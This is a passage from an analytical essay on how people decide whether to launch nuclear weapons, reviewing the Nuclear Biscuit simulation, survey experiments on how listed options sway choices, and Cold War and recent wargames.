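Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals working in Washington. An abstract for a seminar at the program describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. In a controlled observation, everyone goes through the same events and the researchers record what they do. According to the abstract, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally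 when facing an incoming strike. The abstract does not give a launch rate or identify what the experiment varied.

Two other sources give the launch rate, and they disagree. The Financial Times reported that 90% of 79 participants, or about 71 people, chose a counterstrike. Riles gives two-thirds, which would be about 53 of 79. One figure may be wrong, or the two may describe different groups, such as the students and the professionals, or count launches differently. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval runs from about 81% to 95% if 71 of 79 people launched, and from about 56% to 76% if 53 did.

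Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions in the simulation and of follow-up interviews, and requested an embargo until 1 December 2025. These transcripts could be used for a recount, but the deposit lists no related publication. Until someone publishes a count from them, the 90% figure rests on a press report, and "between two-thirds and nine-tenths" is a safer summary.

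Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the claim that people refuse to launch. If only one person in five were willing to launch on an uncertain warning, 79 participants would produce about 16 launches, and 53 would be almost impossible. The single peaceful game on LessWrong is much weaker evidence. The Nuclear Biscuit is also more relevant, because each launch is one person's response to one warning, whereas the generals never received a warning.

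The setting could have pushed participants towards launching, just as the Petrov Day setting discouraged it. Someone playing a president at a desk, with three strike plans in front of them and officers demanding a decision, can infer that they are expected to pick a plan. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* also shows that the project had a campaigning purpose. In it, Weiner said the aim was to force people to grapple with the consequences of current US strategy, as well as to learn how they behave in a crisis. Global Zero, which funded the simulation, wants the United States to end launch on warning and phase out land-based missiles. The launches still count as evidence, but a simulation meant to expose the dangers of a procedure may include more of its pressures than of the things that relieve them.

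*Ivory Item* (2024), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, provides the one relevant case involving a president rather than students or policy professionals. On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter and his senior security officials dialled into a secret "Missile Attack Conference" to respond to a simulated surprise attack on the United States. It was the first such drill to involve a president, and Carter may have authorised a retaliatory launch. Even if he did, the drill is limited evidence of what he would have done in a war, because a president who joins a drill to rehearse a procedure has a reason to complete it.

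### Listing the option not to launch

Every plan Borger was given was a strike. A president can always decline to launch, but military advisers might not point this out, and Weiner suspected that a leader under stress might not think of it. She and her colleagues tested this in a survey experiment. Some people chose only among strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

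Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente put the result more strongly in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. They write that many people choose "no launch" when it is explicitly listed as an option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when it is absent, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. The study is a manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kause, Post and Kütt, *Choosing to use nuclear weapons*. Neither account gives the sample size or the percentages, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Weiner and two other researchers also discussed the option not to launch at a CISAC seminar at Stanford in February 2025, *What Have Survey Experiments Taught Us About Decisions to Use Nuclear Weapons?*

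Weiner told Scientific American that the people who switched to "no launch" would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. She infers that they wanted to hold fire all along but lacked the presence of mind to reject the whole list and ask for something else. If she is right, some people who launched in the Nuclear Biscuit would have preferred not to.

The same pattern has other explanations. People might remember that they could refuse, but assume that refusing was against the rules of the exercise or that a president was expected to act. For them, a "don't launch" option would serve as permission rather than a reminder. The survey may also have made refusal awkward. If respondents had to choose one of three strikes to reach the next page, the strike with the lowest death toll was the closest they could get to refusing. Slovic and his co-authors write that *most* people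 retaliated when the option was absent, which suggests that respondents could refuse somehow, though perhaps not easily.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a real crisis. If people forget they can refuse, training a president might work as well as changing the list. If they need permission, training would help only if it came from people whose approval mattered to them. If the form was the obstacle, the effect might be much smaller in the Oval Office, where a president can simply say no. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by reminding everyone of the right to refuse before the alarm, leaving refusal off the list of options, and letting people answer in their own words.

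Weiner concludes that any briefing must present the choice not to launch with as much visual and audio support as the strikes. That seems sensible under all three explanations, since it takes little effort and removes no option. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente would also add "pause and verify" to the page. This goes beyond the evidence, because the reported comparison concerned a flat refusal rather than a decision to wait. A leader who would launch only if at least 95% sure of an attack, and who is 90% sure, has good reason to wait for the radars but has not decided against retaliating.

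### A survey about using nuclear weapons first

The work on option lists grew out of a 2017 survey that did not involve warning of an attack. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an invented war with Iran, modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945 between invading Japan and bombing its cities. In the scenario, Iran has started the war, more than 10,000 American service members have already died, and a ground offensive would kill another 20,000. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists the three alternatives to that offensive, each an attack on a major Iranian city: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

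Each respondent compared only one of these strikes with the ground war. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, Sagan and Valentino asked respondents which option they preferred and how much they would approve if the government went ahead with the strike. Scientific American reports that about 56% of those offered the smaller nuclear strike preferred it, compared with about 48% of those offered the larger one. In both groups, around 59% would have supported the president's decision to strike. So roughly one in nine of those offered the larger strike would have supported killing two million people even though they did not prefer that option themselves.

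That gap matters to anyone who hopes public disapproval would restrain a leader. But the survey concerns first use and lacks several features of a warning. In its scenario, the war is known to be real, no country's missiles are about to be destroyed, and the United States will win either way. The probability *p* in the launch rule plays no part. The survey measures how people weigh foreign civilians against their own soldiers, which affects how bad they would consider a mistaken launch.

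The strikes also differ in what they achieve. In the Iranian scenario, a nuclear attack saves American soldiers, which many respondents saw as its whole purpose. Retaliating after a warning cannot save the people targeted by the incoming missiles. Yet the reported launch rates are higher for the Nuclear Biscuit than for the Iran survey. According to Riles, Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect military assets instead of human beings.

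### Milder and deadlier strikes on the same list

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the Iranian scenario to test how the available options affect the choice. They recruited 2,957 American adults through the survey platform Prolific in September and October 2024, with about equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Each person read a mock news article about the war and then chose between "continuing the ground war" and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

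The researchers randomly varied the number of civilians the strike would kill, either 100,000 (Group A) or two million (Group B), and the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued. Troop deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, but one version gave no figure and mentioned only public opposition and political tension. In nearly all versions with a troop figure, the strike would prevent all of those deaths.

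Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the article mentioned no troop losses to 50% when it projected 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents favoured a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, although the smaller strike would kill 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved and the larger one 20,000. With 40,000 projected losses, support was still lower than Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000, but the samples differ too much to show that Americans have changed their minds.

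Support for a strike depended on how the article presented the losses, even when the number of lives saved was the same. In one version, the strike reduced deaths among American soldiers from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another, from 8,000 to none. Fewer people supported the strike in the first version, although both saved 8,000 lives. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which each additional loss feels smaller than the one before.

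Later in the survey, everyone received a revised plan in which the military had identified two possible targets, one with 100,000 expected deaths and one with two million. Respondents could choose to strike either target or fight the ground war. The table gives the share of respondents who chose any nuclear strike.

| Strike that people saw first | One strike or ground war | Both strikes or ground war | Smaller strike, second question | Larger strike, second question |
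|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths (Group A) | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| Two million deaths (Group B) | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Adding a milder strike increased total support for nuclear use by more than 12 percentage points. Support rose because 169 people in Group B who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, while only 23 who had chosen the larger strike switched to the ground war. Another 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one, which would have saved lives without making nuclear use more common if nobody else had switched.

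Adding a deadlier strike made almost no difference to the total. This is surprising because marketing researchers have found that an inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive, which is known as the decoy effect. Scientific American used this effect to explain the new findings while the paper was under review. The published version does not support that explanation for Group B, where the new option was the better of the two strikes and so could not be a decoy. A decoy should have worked in Group A, but the smaller strike lost support there. In that group, 39 people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 gave up on bombing and 45 moved from the smaller strike to the larger.

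Group A provides a check on whether people change their answers simply because they are asked again. Its members also answered twice, and their total hardly changed.

In the second question, shown on the right-hand side of the table, both groups had the same list of options, and the only planned difference was which strike they had seen earlier. In Group B, 40.0% chose a nuclear strike, compared with 32.2% in Group A. With more than 1,200 people in each group, the gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who had already considered killing two million seem to have found killing 100,000 more acceptable than people who had started with 100,000.

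Someone decides which options appear in a president's briefing, alongside their estimated deaths, and in what order. Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could use such a list to manipulate a leader, consciously or not. Their data support this concern for lists that show a limited strike after a massive one, because the limited strike attracts people who would have rejected the massive one. Military planners usually defend limited options as a way to avoid killing millions, and in Group B these options did draw most supporters of the larger strike away from it. Whether that reduction is worth the added support for a limited strike depends on how likely a limited strike is to lead to a large war, which the survey did not address.

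### Respondents' own reasons

After the second question, respondents explained their choices in writing, and their comments help show how the smaller strike gained support. Many judged it against the larger strike rather than by its own effects. One person, after saying that they hated thinking this way, wrote that 100,000 deaths seemed "way better than 2 million" and "kind of like a bargain". Others calculated the ratio of Iranian to American deaths. One of them, who had read that 20,000 Americans would die, found five to one easier to accept than the ratio for the larger strike.

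Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing, the tendency for feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. Considered alone, 100,000 deaths and two million deaths both feel like a very large number, but when respondents compare them, the smaller toll is obviously better, and they can mistake "better" for "acceptable".

The comparison had the opposite effect on a few people. One had first chosen to kill 100,000 civilians but decided, after seeing the two strikes together, that soldiers, unlike civilians, had known what they were signing up for. A few respondents wanted to punish Iran and denied that it had any innocent civilians. About 70% of those who chose the ground war both times considered their choice virtuous, as did about 65% of those who supported a nuclear strike.

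People gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not show what caused the choices. Respondents also rated how important it was to them that killing 100,000 people was "somehow better" than killing two million. Support for the smaller strike was about 46 percentage points higher among those who rated this moderately or very important. Some may have chosen the strike because of the comparison, while others may have used the comparison to justify a strike they already wanted. The difference between the randomly assigned Groups A and B is better evidence that comparison changes choices.

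Support for a strike also varied greatly with personal attitudes, so an average launch rate is a poor guide to what a particular president would do. The researchers counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People with five or more were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with none or one. These attitudes explain most of the difference between the parties. In Group A, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose the strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Women supported a strike more often than men in all ten versions of the article that projected between 100 and 40,000 troop deaths, and less often than men when it mentioned no troop losses.

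About 70% of all choices were for the ground war. The people who made them wrote about the immorality of killing civilians, the danger of escalation and the precedent a strike would set for other countries. Petrov held back because he doubted that an attack was happening, whereas these people accepted every fact in the article and still would not use the weapons. They might still retaliate after an attack on their own country, since that would not be first use.

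### Which causes researchers have tested

Between two-thirds and nine-tenths of participants launched in the Nuclear Biscuit, compared with less than half of the respondents in Slovic and colleagues' survey. Any of several differences between the studies could explain the gap: who attacked first, whether the evidence was certain, whether a non-nuclear option was listed, how long people had to decide, whether they saw a countdown, whether they wore a headset, and whether they were playing a president or giving an opinion.

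| Possible cause | Reported comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't launch" on the list | Yes, in a survey | More people decline; size not reported |
| A milder strike on the list | Yes, in a survey | Nuclear use rises from 27.6% to 40.0% |
| A deadlier strike on the list | Yes, in a survey | Almost no change, 31.6% to 32.2% |
| Expected losses on one's own side | Yes, in a survey | Support for the smaller strike rises from 13.8% to 50% |
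| An option to wait for more evidence | None | Unknown |
| An adviser who urges a launch | None | Unknown |
| A short deadline | None | Unknown |
| Playing the president | None | Unknown |
| How certain the warning is | None | Unknown |

Weiner and Kütt's abstract does not identify what they varied, so their experiment may have tested one of the causes in the lower half of the table. But a sample of that size could detect only a large effect. Suppose all 79 people took part and half had a longer deadline. If 90% launched under the short deadline, launches would have to fall to about 64% under the longer one for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 people in each group, which would be difficult because each person has to use the headset separately.

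Time pressure is the most popular explanation for the high launch rate, and it is plausible. People in a hurry consider fewer alternatives, and Weiner expects a frightened president to forget that he can refuse. But a deadline is not necessary, since about three in ten survey respondents on Prolific chose to destroy a city without one. A deadline could also work against launching, because a president who is still undecided when time runs out has in effect ridden out the attack.

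The evidence on advisers is indirect. In the Nuclear Biscuit, Strategic Command hurries the president, but nobody has reported what participants do when the officers stay calm or when one of them argues for waiting. In an article carried by the Deccan Herald, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf suggests that the order in which advisers speak may sway a leader. The difference between Groups A and B lends this some support by showing that the order of options matters, but the order of speakers is a separate question. Slovic and colleagues recommend that procedures require structured dissent, and a simulation could test that by giving one adviser the job of objecting.

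Playing the president might make participants more willing to launch, because they feel a duty to respond on behalf of a country under attack. The responsibility might also make them more cautious than respondents who are only giving an opinion. Sagan and Valentino's second question comes closest to testing this. More people would support a president's strike that kills two million people than would choose it themselves, which suggests that some people apply a looser standard when someone else is responsible. Participants playing the president can't apply that looser standard, because they are responsible for the decision themselves.

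The certainty of the warning is the factor most relevant to ambiguous warning. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit heard that the alarm might be false, and most of them launched anyway. This could mean that they judged an attack likely enough to justify launching, or that they disregarded the doubt once the countdown had started. Better sensors would prevent mistaken launches in the first case but would help much less in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to run the same script with a warning that was 50% reliable for some participants and 99% reliable for others. If both groups launched equally often, the reliability of the warning did not affect the decision.

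## Reasons officials gave for holding back in Cold War games

The games that American officials and strategists played during the Cold War are more useful than launch rates for understanding why people launched or held fire, because the players argued for days and note-takers wrote down much of what they said. Most of these games differed from the Nuclear Biscuit, however, because players had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or a losing war, and seldom had to decide whether a reported attack was real.

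### Two games at the RAND Corporation

In the mid-1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force, built rival simulations of the Cold War, both called the Cold War Game. Players in the mathematicians' version went to nuclear war several times, while players in the social scientists' version never did. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs both games from RAND's archives and argues that realism accounted for the difference.

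The mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies, and they tried to keep the players' judgement out of it. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared the human player to "an analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. In a two-week game, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another's industries, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. All the players could see one another's boards.

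In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs on each other among their first moves, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final game covered about two years of imagined time before atomic war ended it.

The social scientists thought this design was absurd. They replaced the boards with three teams of specialists, who played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A team could attempt almost anything, but it submitted each move in writing to referees, who could ask for its reasons, change the move if it was not feasible, and leak true or false information about it to the other side. A separate group played "Nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders.

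RAND ran this version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds were trials lasting a few days. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, with about a dozen staff giving it half their time. In the fourth, 13 people, including three senior State Department diplomats, worked almost full-time for a month.

W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that the players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. When Davison later ran a similar game at MIT, a graduate student and firm Democrat said that for the first time in his life he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

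### Did realism produce the restraint?

Emery argues that realistic detail made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions, and that this feeling engaged moral intuitions that held them back, even though nobody made an explicitly moral argument. The mathematicians' players saw deaths only as percentages, so they had no similar reaction. If self-interest or fear of retaliation were enough to produce restraint, Emery reasons, both groups should have shown it.

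That last step would work only if nuclear war did the players equal damage in both games. The mathematicians' rules for a hydrogen-bomb attack, which Emery reproduces, suggest that it did not. The rules appear to work as follows. A country that attacked before being attacked that year destroyed 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military forces, if the target had not been attacked the year before. Otherwise it destroyed 30%, 15% and 15%. An attack at the highest level always destroyed 60%, 40% and 30%.

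Emery takes the table as evidence that the designers treated the horrors of nuclear war as certain and measurable. The table also gave players an incentive to shoot first. Except at the highest level, if a victim fired back in the same year, the attacker lost half as large a share of his population as the victim had. A player who expected war could therefore halve his own losses by starting it. Only the worst attack on a country in a given year counted, so no country could lose more than 40% of its people in a year. Under these rules, a player could decide to bomb early by cold calculation, without any failure of moral feeling.

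The social scientists' rules favoured restraint. Referees recorded only moves they judged feasible and could reject any that did not fit a country's past behaviour, so they might well have blocked an unprovoked hydrogen-bomb attack. The Americans were free to look for the best strategy, but the other teams had to act as they believed their governments would. A Soviet team that held fire was therefore predicting what Moscow would do, not making a moral choice. At one point the Soviet team adopted a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoided dramatic aggression, which divided the NATO players and gave them nothing to retaliate against.

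The players and the purposes also differed. The social scientists recruited regional experts and diplomats, whereas the mathematicians' game had one political scientist among its players, and he complained that it allowed no real political action. Herbert Goldhamer, who helped design the social scientists' game, wanted it to move slowly so that players could discuss the issues. There were too many differences and too few games to tell which difference mattered. Four rounds without a nuclear launch are consistent with a launch rate as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

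Emery concedes that it is "not certain" why the mathematicians' players launched, and suggests that they may have been testing the limits of the game or may not have taken it seriously. RAND recorded the play, but Emery found no machine there that could play the recordings. The players' feelings are therefore unknown, and the comparison of emotions has good evidence on only one side. Even that evidence comes largely from people who helped build or run the game.

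The Nuclear Biscuit is far more immersive than a written game, yet most of its participants launched, which is a problem for any simple theory that realism encourages restraint. Realism might still encourage restraint when players have weeks to think about what a war would do, and have the opposite effect when they have minutes. The social scientists' players did think about this, and their discussions of European defence produced a "growing awareness of the huge casualties" that atomic war would cause there. Emery says the mathematicians' players did not discuss these casualties.

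A fairer test would use the mathematicians' rules for every group and vary only the presentation. Some groups would see percentages on a board, while others would play named officials and receive reports from the bombed cities. If the second set launched less often, the difference could not be due to the rules.

### Pauly's study of 26 games

The social scientists' method spread from RAND to the Pentagon and to MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the archives of such games to study why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Earlier researchers had relied on historical cases and public surveys. Pauly wanted evidence about the people who might advise a president, because "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons", according to the notice for a talk in the Belfer Center's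 *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*.

He collected records of 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 by diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists. Their opponents included countries with and without nuclear weapons. SIGMA I-64, a game about escalation in Vietnam, illustrates the format. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, it lasted from 6 to 9 April 1964 and had three teams of about 15 players from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The planning papers include an invitation to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and his acceptance.

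Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, or about 8%. Treating the games as independent trials of one question gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 25%. This is only a rough guide, because the scenarios differed and some players may have taken part more than once.

According to Emery, in the exceptional games where players did launch nuclear weapons, they did so when American troops faced a serious defeat, and they regretted it afterwards. One of them found it "sobering and disturbing" that a handful of men could decide the fate of hundreds of millions. Both players who held back and players who launched could be strongly affected by the decision, which is another reason to doubt that strong emotion reliably leads to restraint. Of 77 people who answered a question about their emotional involvement in the MIT games, 64.9% described it as "extreme" or "intense".

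Pauly searched the records for five kinds of argument to find out why players held back. Ludvik's review of the study, *Article Review 120* (2019), gives the number of games in which each appeared.

| Reason | What players argued | Games | Games where it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The other side would retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work | 9 | 1 |
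| Reputation | Allies, the public or colleagues would think worse of the user | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Using them would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | Using them would weaken the tradition of non-use | 1 | 0 |

Pauly found that concern for practicality and reputation restrained players even against opponents without nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why they held back.

The most concrete arguments were practical. After the 1972 game EPSILON 72, players reported that none of them had seen "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting. They also could not find anyone who would promise that a nuclear strike would not escalate, or that escalation would achieve "any political objectives" worth having. *DETEX* (Bloomfield, 1965) describes exercises on naval weapons in crises. The designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and the risk of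 using them low, but the American team still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter another attack.

That result is more informative than restraint in a game that offered no temptation. Arnold tried to create a similar temptation on LessWrong by weighting the rewards towards a strike, but the DETEX players had professional experience and a military problem to solve.

### What stated reasons can prove

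Ludvik admires the use of game records but doubts that they can separate the five reasons. In the games where players mentioned reputation, ethics or precedent, they always gave another reason too. Any of these three might have stopped them by itself or only in combination with fear of retaliation or doubts about the weapons' usefulness. The records support an independent effect for deterrence and, to a limited degree, for practicality, which was the only reason given in one game.

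His second complaint is that the appendix to Pauly's study describes most scenarios in only a few words, although a decision not to use nuclear weapons is informative only if there was some reason to use them. The appendix calls POLEX I the "Poland crisis", for example. If the Soviet Union was suppressing an ally in that game, as it did in Hungary in 1956, non-use needs little explanation. Emery adds only that an early MIT game, apparently the same one, began with the fall of the Polish government. Counting only the games in which players were seriously tempted to use nuclear weapons would leave fewer than 26 and could raise the launch rate. For example, if ten games qualified, including the two with launches, the rate would be 20%.

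Ludvik also considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. Pauly coded the EPSILON 72 discussion as deterrence, although the players also said that they had no use for the weapons. He coded the DETEX remark as ambiguous, although it could count as practicality. If neither game already counts under practicality because of another passage, these two changes would raise its total from 9 to 11, nearly level with deterrence at 12. The ranking of the leading reasons could therefore change with a few coding decisions, but their lead over precedent is much larger. Having two people classify every passage separately and report how often they agreed would show how much the results depend on one reader's judgement.

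In one passage Ludvik counts three games in which officials gave ethical reasons for holding back, but in another he counts two references to ethics. Both figures are low, and he concludes that few policymakers shared a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. Emery offers another explanation for why officials rarely raised ethics. He draws on Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that they treated humanitarian objections as emotional and inexpert. People who had such objections would have had good reason to present them as doubts about military effectiveness.

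The records cannot settle this disagreement, because moral reasons would be missing from them under either explanation. Ordinary Americans who rejected a strike on Iran in Slovic and colleagues' survey did write that killing civilians was immoral, but they answered anonymously, while officials spoke in front of colleagues. Future games could ask each player for private reasons before the group discussion. If players gave moral reasons privately but not in the discussion, that would support Emery's explanation.

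Pauly takes a middle position. He finds that officials rarely called nuclear use immoral but did "feel a common responsibility to avoid nuclear war". He does not seem to have published a reply to Ludvik, since his CV (Pauly 2026) lists the review but no reply. It also lists a working paper on "first and second-order beliefs" in the same kind of games, meaning what players themselves believe and what they think others believe. The distinction matters for reputation because an official who finds a weapon acceptable can still hold back if he expects everyone else to condemn its use.

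Any conclusion about real leaders also depends on how seriously the players took the games. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2021), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, stress the ecological validity of wargames, meaning how closely the setting resembles the one it represents. One piece of evidence is a remark by the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had taken part in games by the economist Thomas Schelling only months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis, he remarked on "how realistic Schelling's games are". This supports the realism of the discussions more than that of the decisions, since the United States did not launch a nuclear attack during the crisis.

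Ludvik is more confident in another of Pauly's findings, that senior players were more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. A televised simulation described in The Harvard Crimson fits this pattern. Its players ran invented countries for five weeks. They fought a large but inconclusive war for the first four weeks and caused a nuclear holocaust in the last, despite having plenty of time to think. But a single television programme is weak evidence about amateurs in general, and these players differed from Pauly's officials in many ways besides experience.

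### Games that escalated to nuclear war

Experienced players can also lose control of a war. In Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983, the Soviet side attacked with chemical and biological weapons, NATO replied with a small nuclear strike, and the exchange grew into general nuclear war. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post based on the journalist William Langewiesche's account of the game, argues that this outcome is unsurprising. A country can try to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in one surprise attack, or it can add nuclear weapons to a conventional war once the enemy crosses some line. In the second case, the post argues, escalation has "no natural breakpoint".

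Proud Prophet shows that the outcomes in Pauly's table depend on where the game begins, though one game cannot show that a limited nuclear strike always leads to an unlimited war. Pauly's players mostly faced a threshold that nobody had crossed. In Proud Prophet, the enemy had already used forbidden weapons, so a nuclear reply would have seemed less of a break with past practice and attracted less blame. After that reply, avoiding being the first to use nuclear weapons was no longer a reason to hold back.

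*Confronting Armageddon* (CSIS, 2024) describes a series of games about a more recent danger, a war over Taiwan. CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran the games with MIT. Players acted as operational commanders and could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. The games followed many different paths, and CSIS compares starting nuclear use to rolling "iron dice" because a team that started it could not control what followed.

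A count of nuclear use in the CSIS games would not be comparable with Pauly's two in 26, because CSIS did not set out to estimate how likely nuclear use would be. It concentrated on military considerations and kept political ones to a minimum. That is a sensible way to find out when a commander would see a military advantage in nuclear weapons, but it leaves out much of what restrained Pauly's officials, who worried about allies, the public and their peers. A president could also reject a commander's advice for reasons that the game left out.

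*Politically Unthinkable*, a 2024 article on the design of nuclear wargame scenarios, examines why nuclear use happens in scenarios but has not happened in practice since 1945. It argues that designers should include the political factors visible in real crises. Games built this way would probably produce fewer launches. It is harder to say whether they would also be more accurate, because no nuclear power has fought a war in which it expected to lose everything.

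### From first use to an uncertain warning

An officer or president who receives a warning faces different consequences from a commander who is losing a conventional war. The table shows how each reason for restraint differs between the two situations. The first five rows follow Pauly's categories, and the last gives Petrov's reason.

| Reason for holding back | Before anyone has used nuclear weapons | After a warning that may be false |
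|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Launching invites an attack on one's own country | Weakens as a real attack becomes more likely |
| Lack of military need | Conventional weapons can do the job | They cannot stop missiles in flight, but waiting may cost little |
| Reputation | The first user takes the blame | Firing on a false alarm would bring blame, but so might failing to answer a real attack |
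| Precedent | Launching ends the tradition of non-use | A real attacker would already have ended it |
| Ethics | Killing civilians is wrong | Unchanged for people who also reject retaliation |
| Doubt about the attack | Does not arise | Often the main reason |

Fear of retaliation, the most common reason in Pauly's games, changes in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Let R be the loss from an enemy attack. In a conventional war, a leader who launches first and is certain of retaliation brings about the whole of R. After a warning, if the attack is real with probability *p*, the enemy's missiles are already on their way in that fraction of cases. Launching causes the attack only in the others, so the expected loss that it adds is

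$$(1-p)R$$

With the invented sensors from earlier, a single alarm in peacetime gives a *p* of about 9%, so fear of retaliation keeps 91% of its force. At a *p* of 90%, that fear keeps only 10%, or somewhat more if the enemy has held back missiles that it might fire in response to a launch. The officials' main reason for holding back therefore largely disappears when a warning is convincing. It still applies when a warning is weak, but it helps only if the leader recognises that the warning is weak.

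The EPSILON 72 players doubted that nuclear weapons would achieve anything worth the risk. A president could have a similar practical doubt about whether retaliating now instead of in an hour would be worth the risk. In the launch threshold, this doubt makes L small.

Other analysts have listed reasons that apply mainly to first use. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, writes that a leader considering nuclear use against a country without nuclear weapons might fear severe economic sanctions, consider it out of proportion to the aims of the war, or worry that it would look weak. After a reported attack, a leader might instead worry that doing nothing would look weak. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), in a longer paper on the same subject, warns that no such list can predict what a leader will do.

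Pauly's five categories do not include the reason closest to Petrov's, that the attack is probably not happening. This makes sense because players had no reason to doubt the control team when it told them that enemy troops had crossed a border. RAND's social scientists came closer to simulating ambiguous warning by letting referees leak false information about an opponent's moves. But according to Emery, even their game did not allow for a misperception leading to a nuclear launch.

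## What players do when they doubt their own command system

A leader can be sure that an enemy is preparing to attack and still doubt that an order to retaliate would reach the missiles. That doubt could be as dangerous as a false alarm, because a leader who expects to lose control of his weapons has a reason to use them while he can. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested this idea in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) with the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people in 115 teams played between May 2018 and May 2020. Few teams chose a nuclear attack, and none cited fear of losing control as the reason in its plan. But some teams with that fear gave the launch decision to lower commanders or machines.

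### The International Crisis Wargame

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. The players chose their own roles, such as head of state, minister of defence and intelligence adviser. Their neighbour, Other State, had equal military and economic strength, and both countries had nuclear weapons.

In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. It then claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. All 115 teams played the first scenario, and 97 also played the second.

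The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber exploit (a secret way to attack Other State's nuclear command system), a cyber vulnerability (a weakness in the team's own system), both, or neither. Teams with the exploit read that it would very probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Teams with the vulnerability read intelligence reports that Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's system, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

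Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a single cyberattack could hardly do this to a real command system unless the system was highly centralised and had few backups. They chose an extreme case on purpose, because if such a powerful attack had barely changed what players did, weaker ones would be unlikely to matter.

Each team then wrote a response plan. On the form reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, teams described their overall strategy and desired end state, and could tick any of 16 listed actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Players also explained their reasons in individual surveys. For the second scenario, the researchers searched the written part of each plan for counterforce campaigns. Only one of the 16 actions was a nuclear attack, so a team could decide against one without requesting an unlisted option. In the Nuclear Biscuit, every option on the desk was a strike.

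### Predictions about fear and confidence

Schneider and colleagues compared three predictions. Many scholars expect fear to lead to a launch, and the launch threshold, C/(C + L), shows why. In this game, *p* is the probability that Other State is about to strike, and L includes the benefit of firing while orders still get through. If C is 95 and L is 5, the threshold is 95%. If a weakness in the command system raises L to 20, the threshold falls to 95/115, or about 83%, and a leader who is 90% sure of an attack would now launch. The same fear might lead a team to put its nuclear forces on alert, to choose predelegation (authorizing lower commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the leadership), or to automate the decision.

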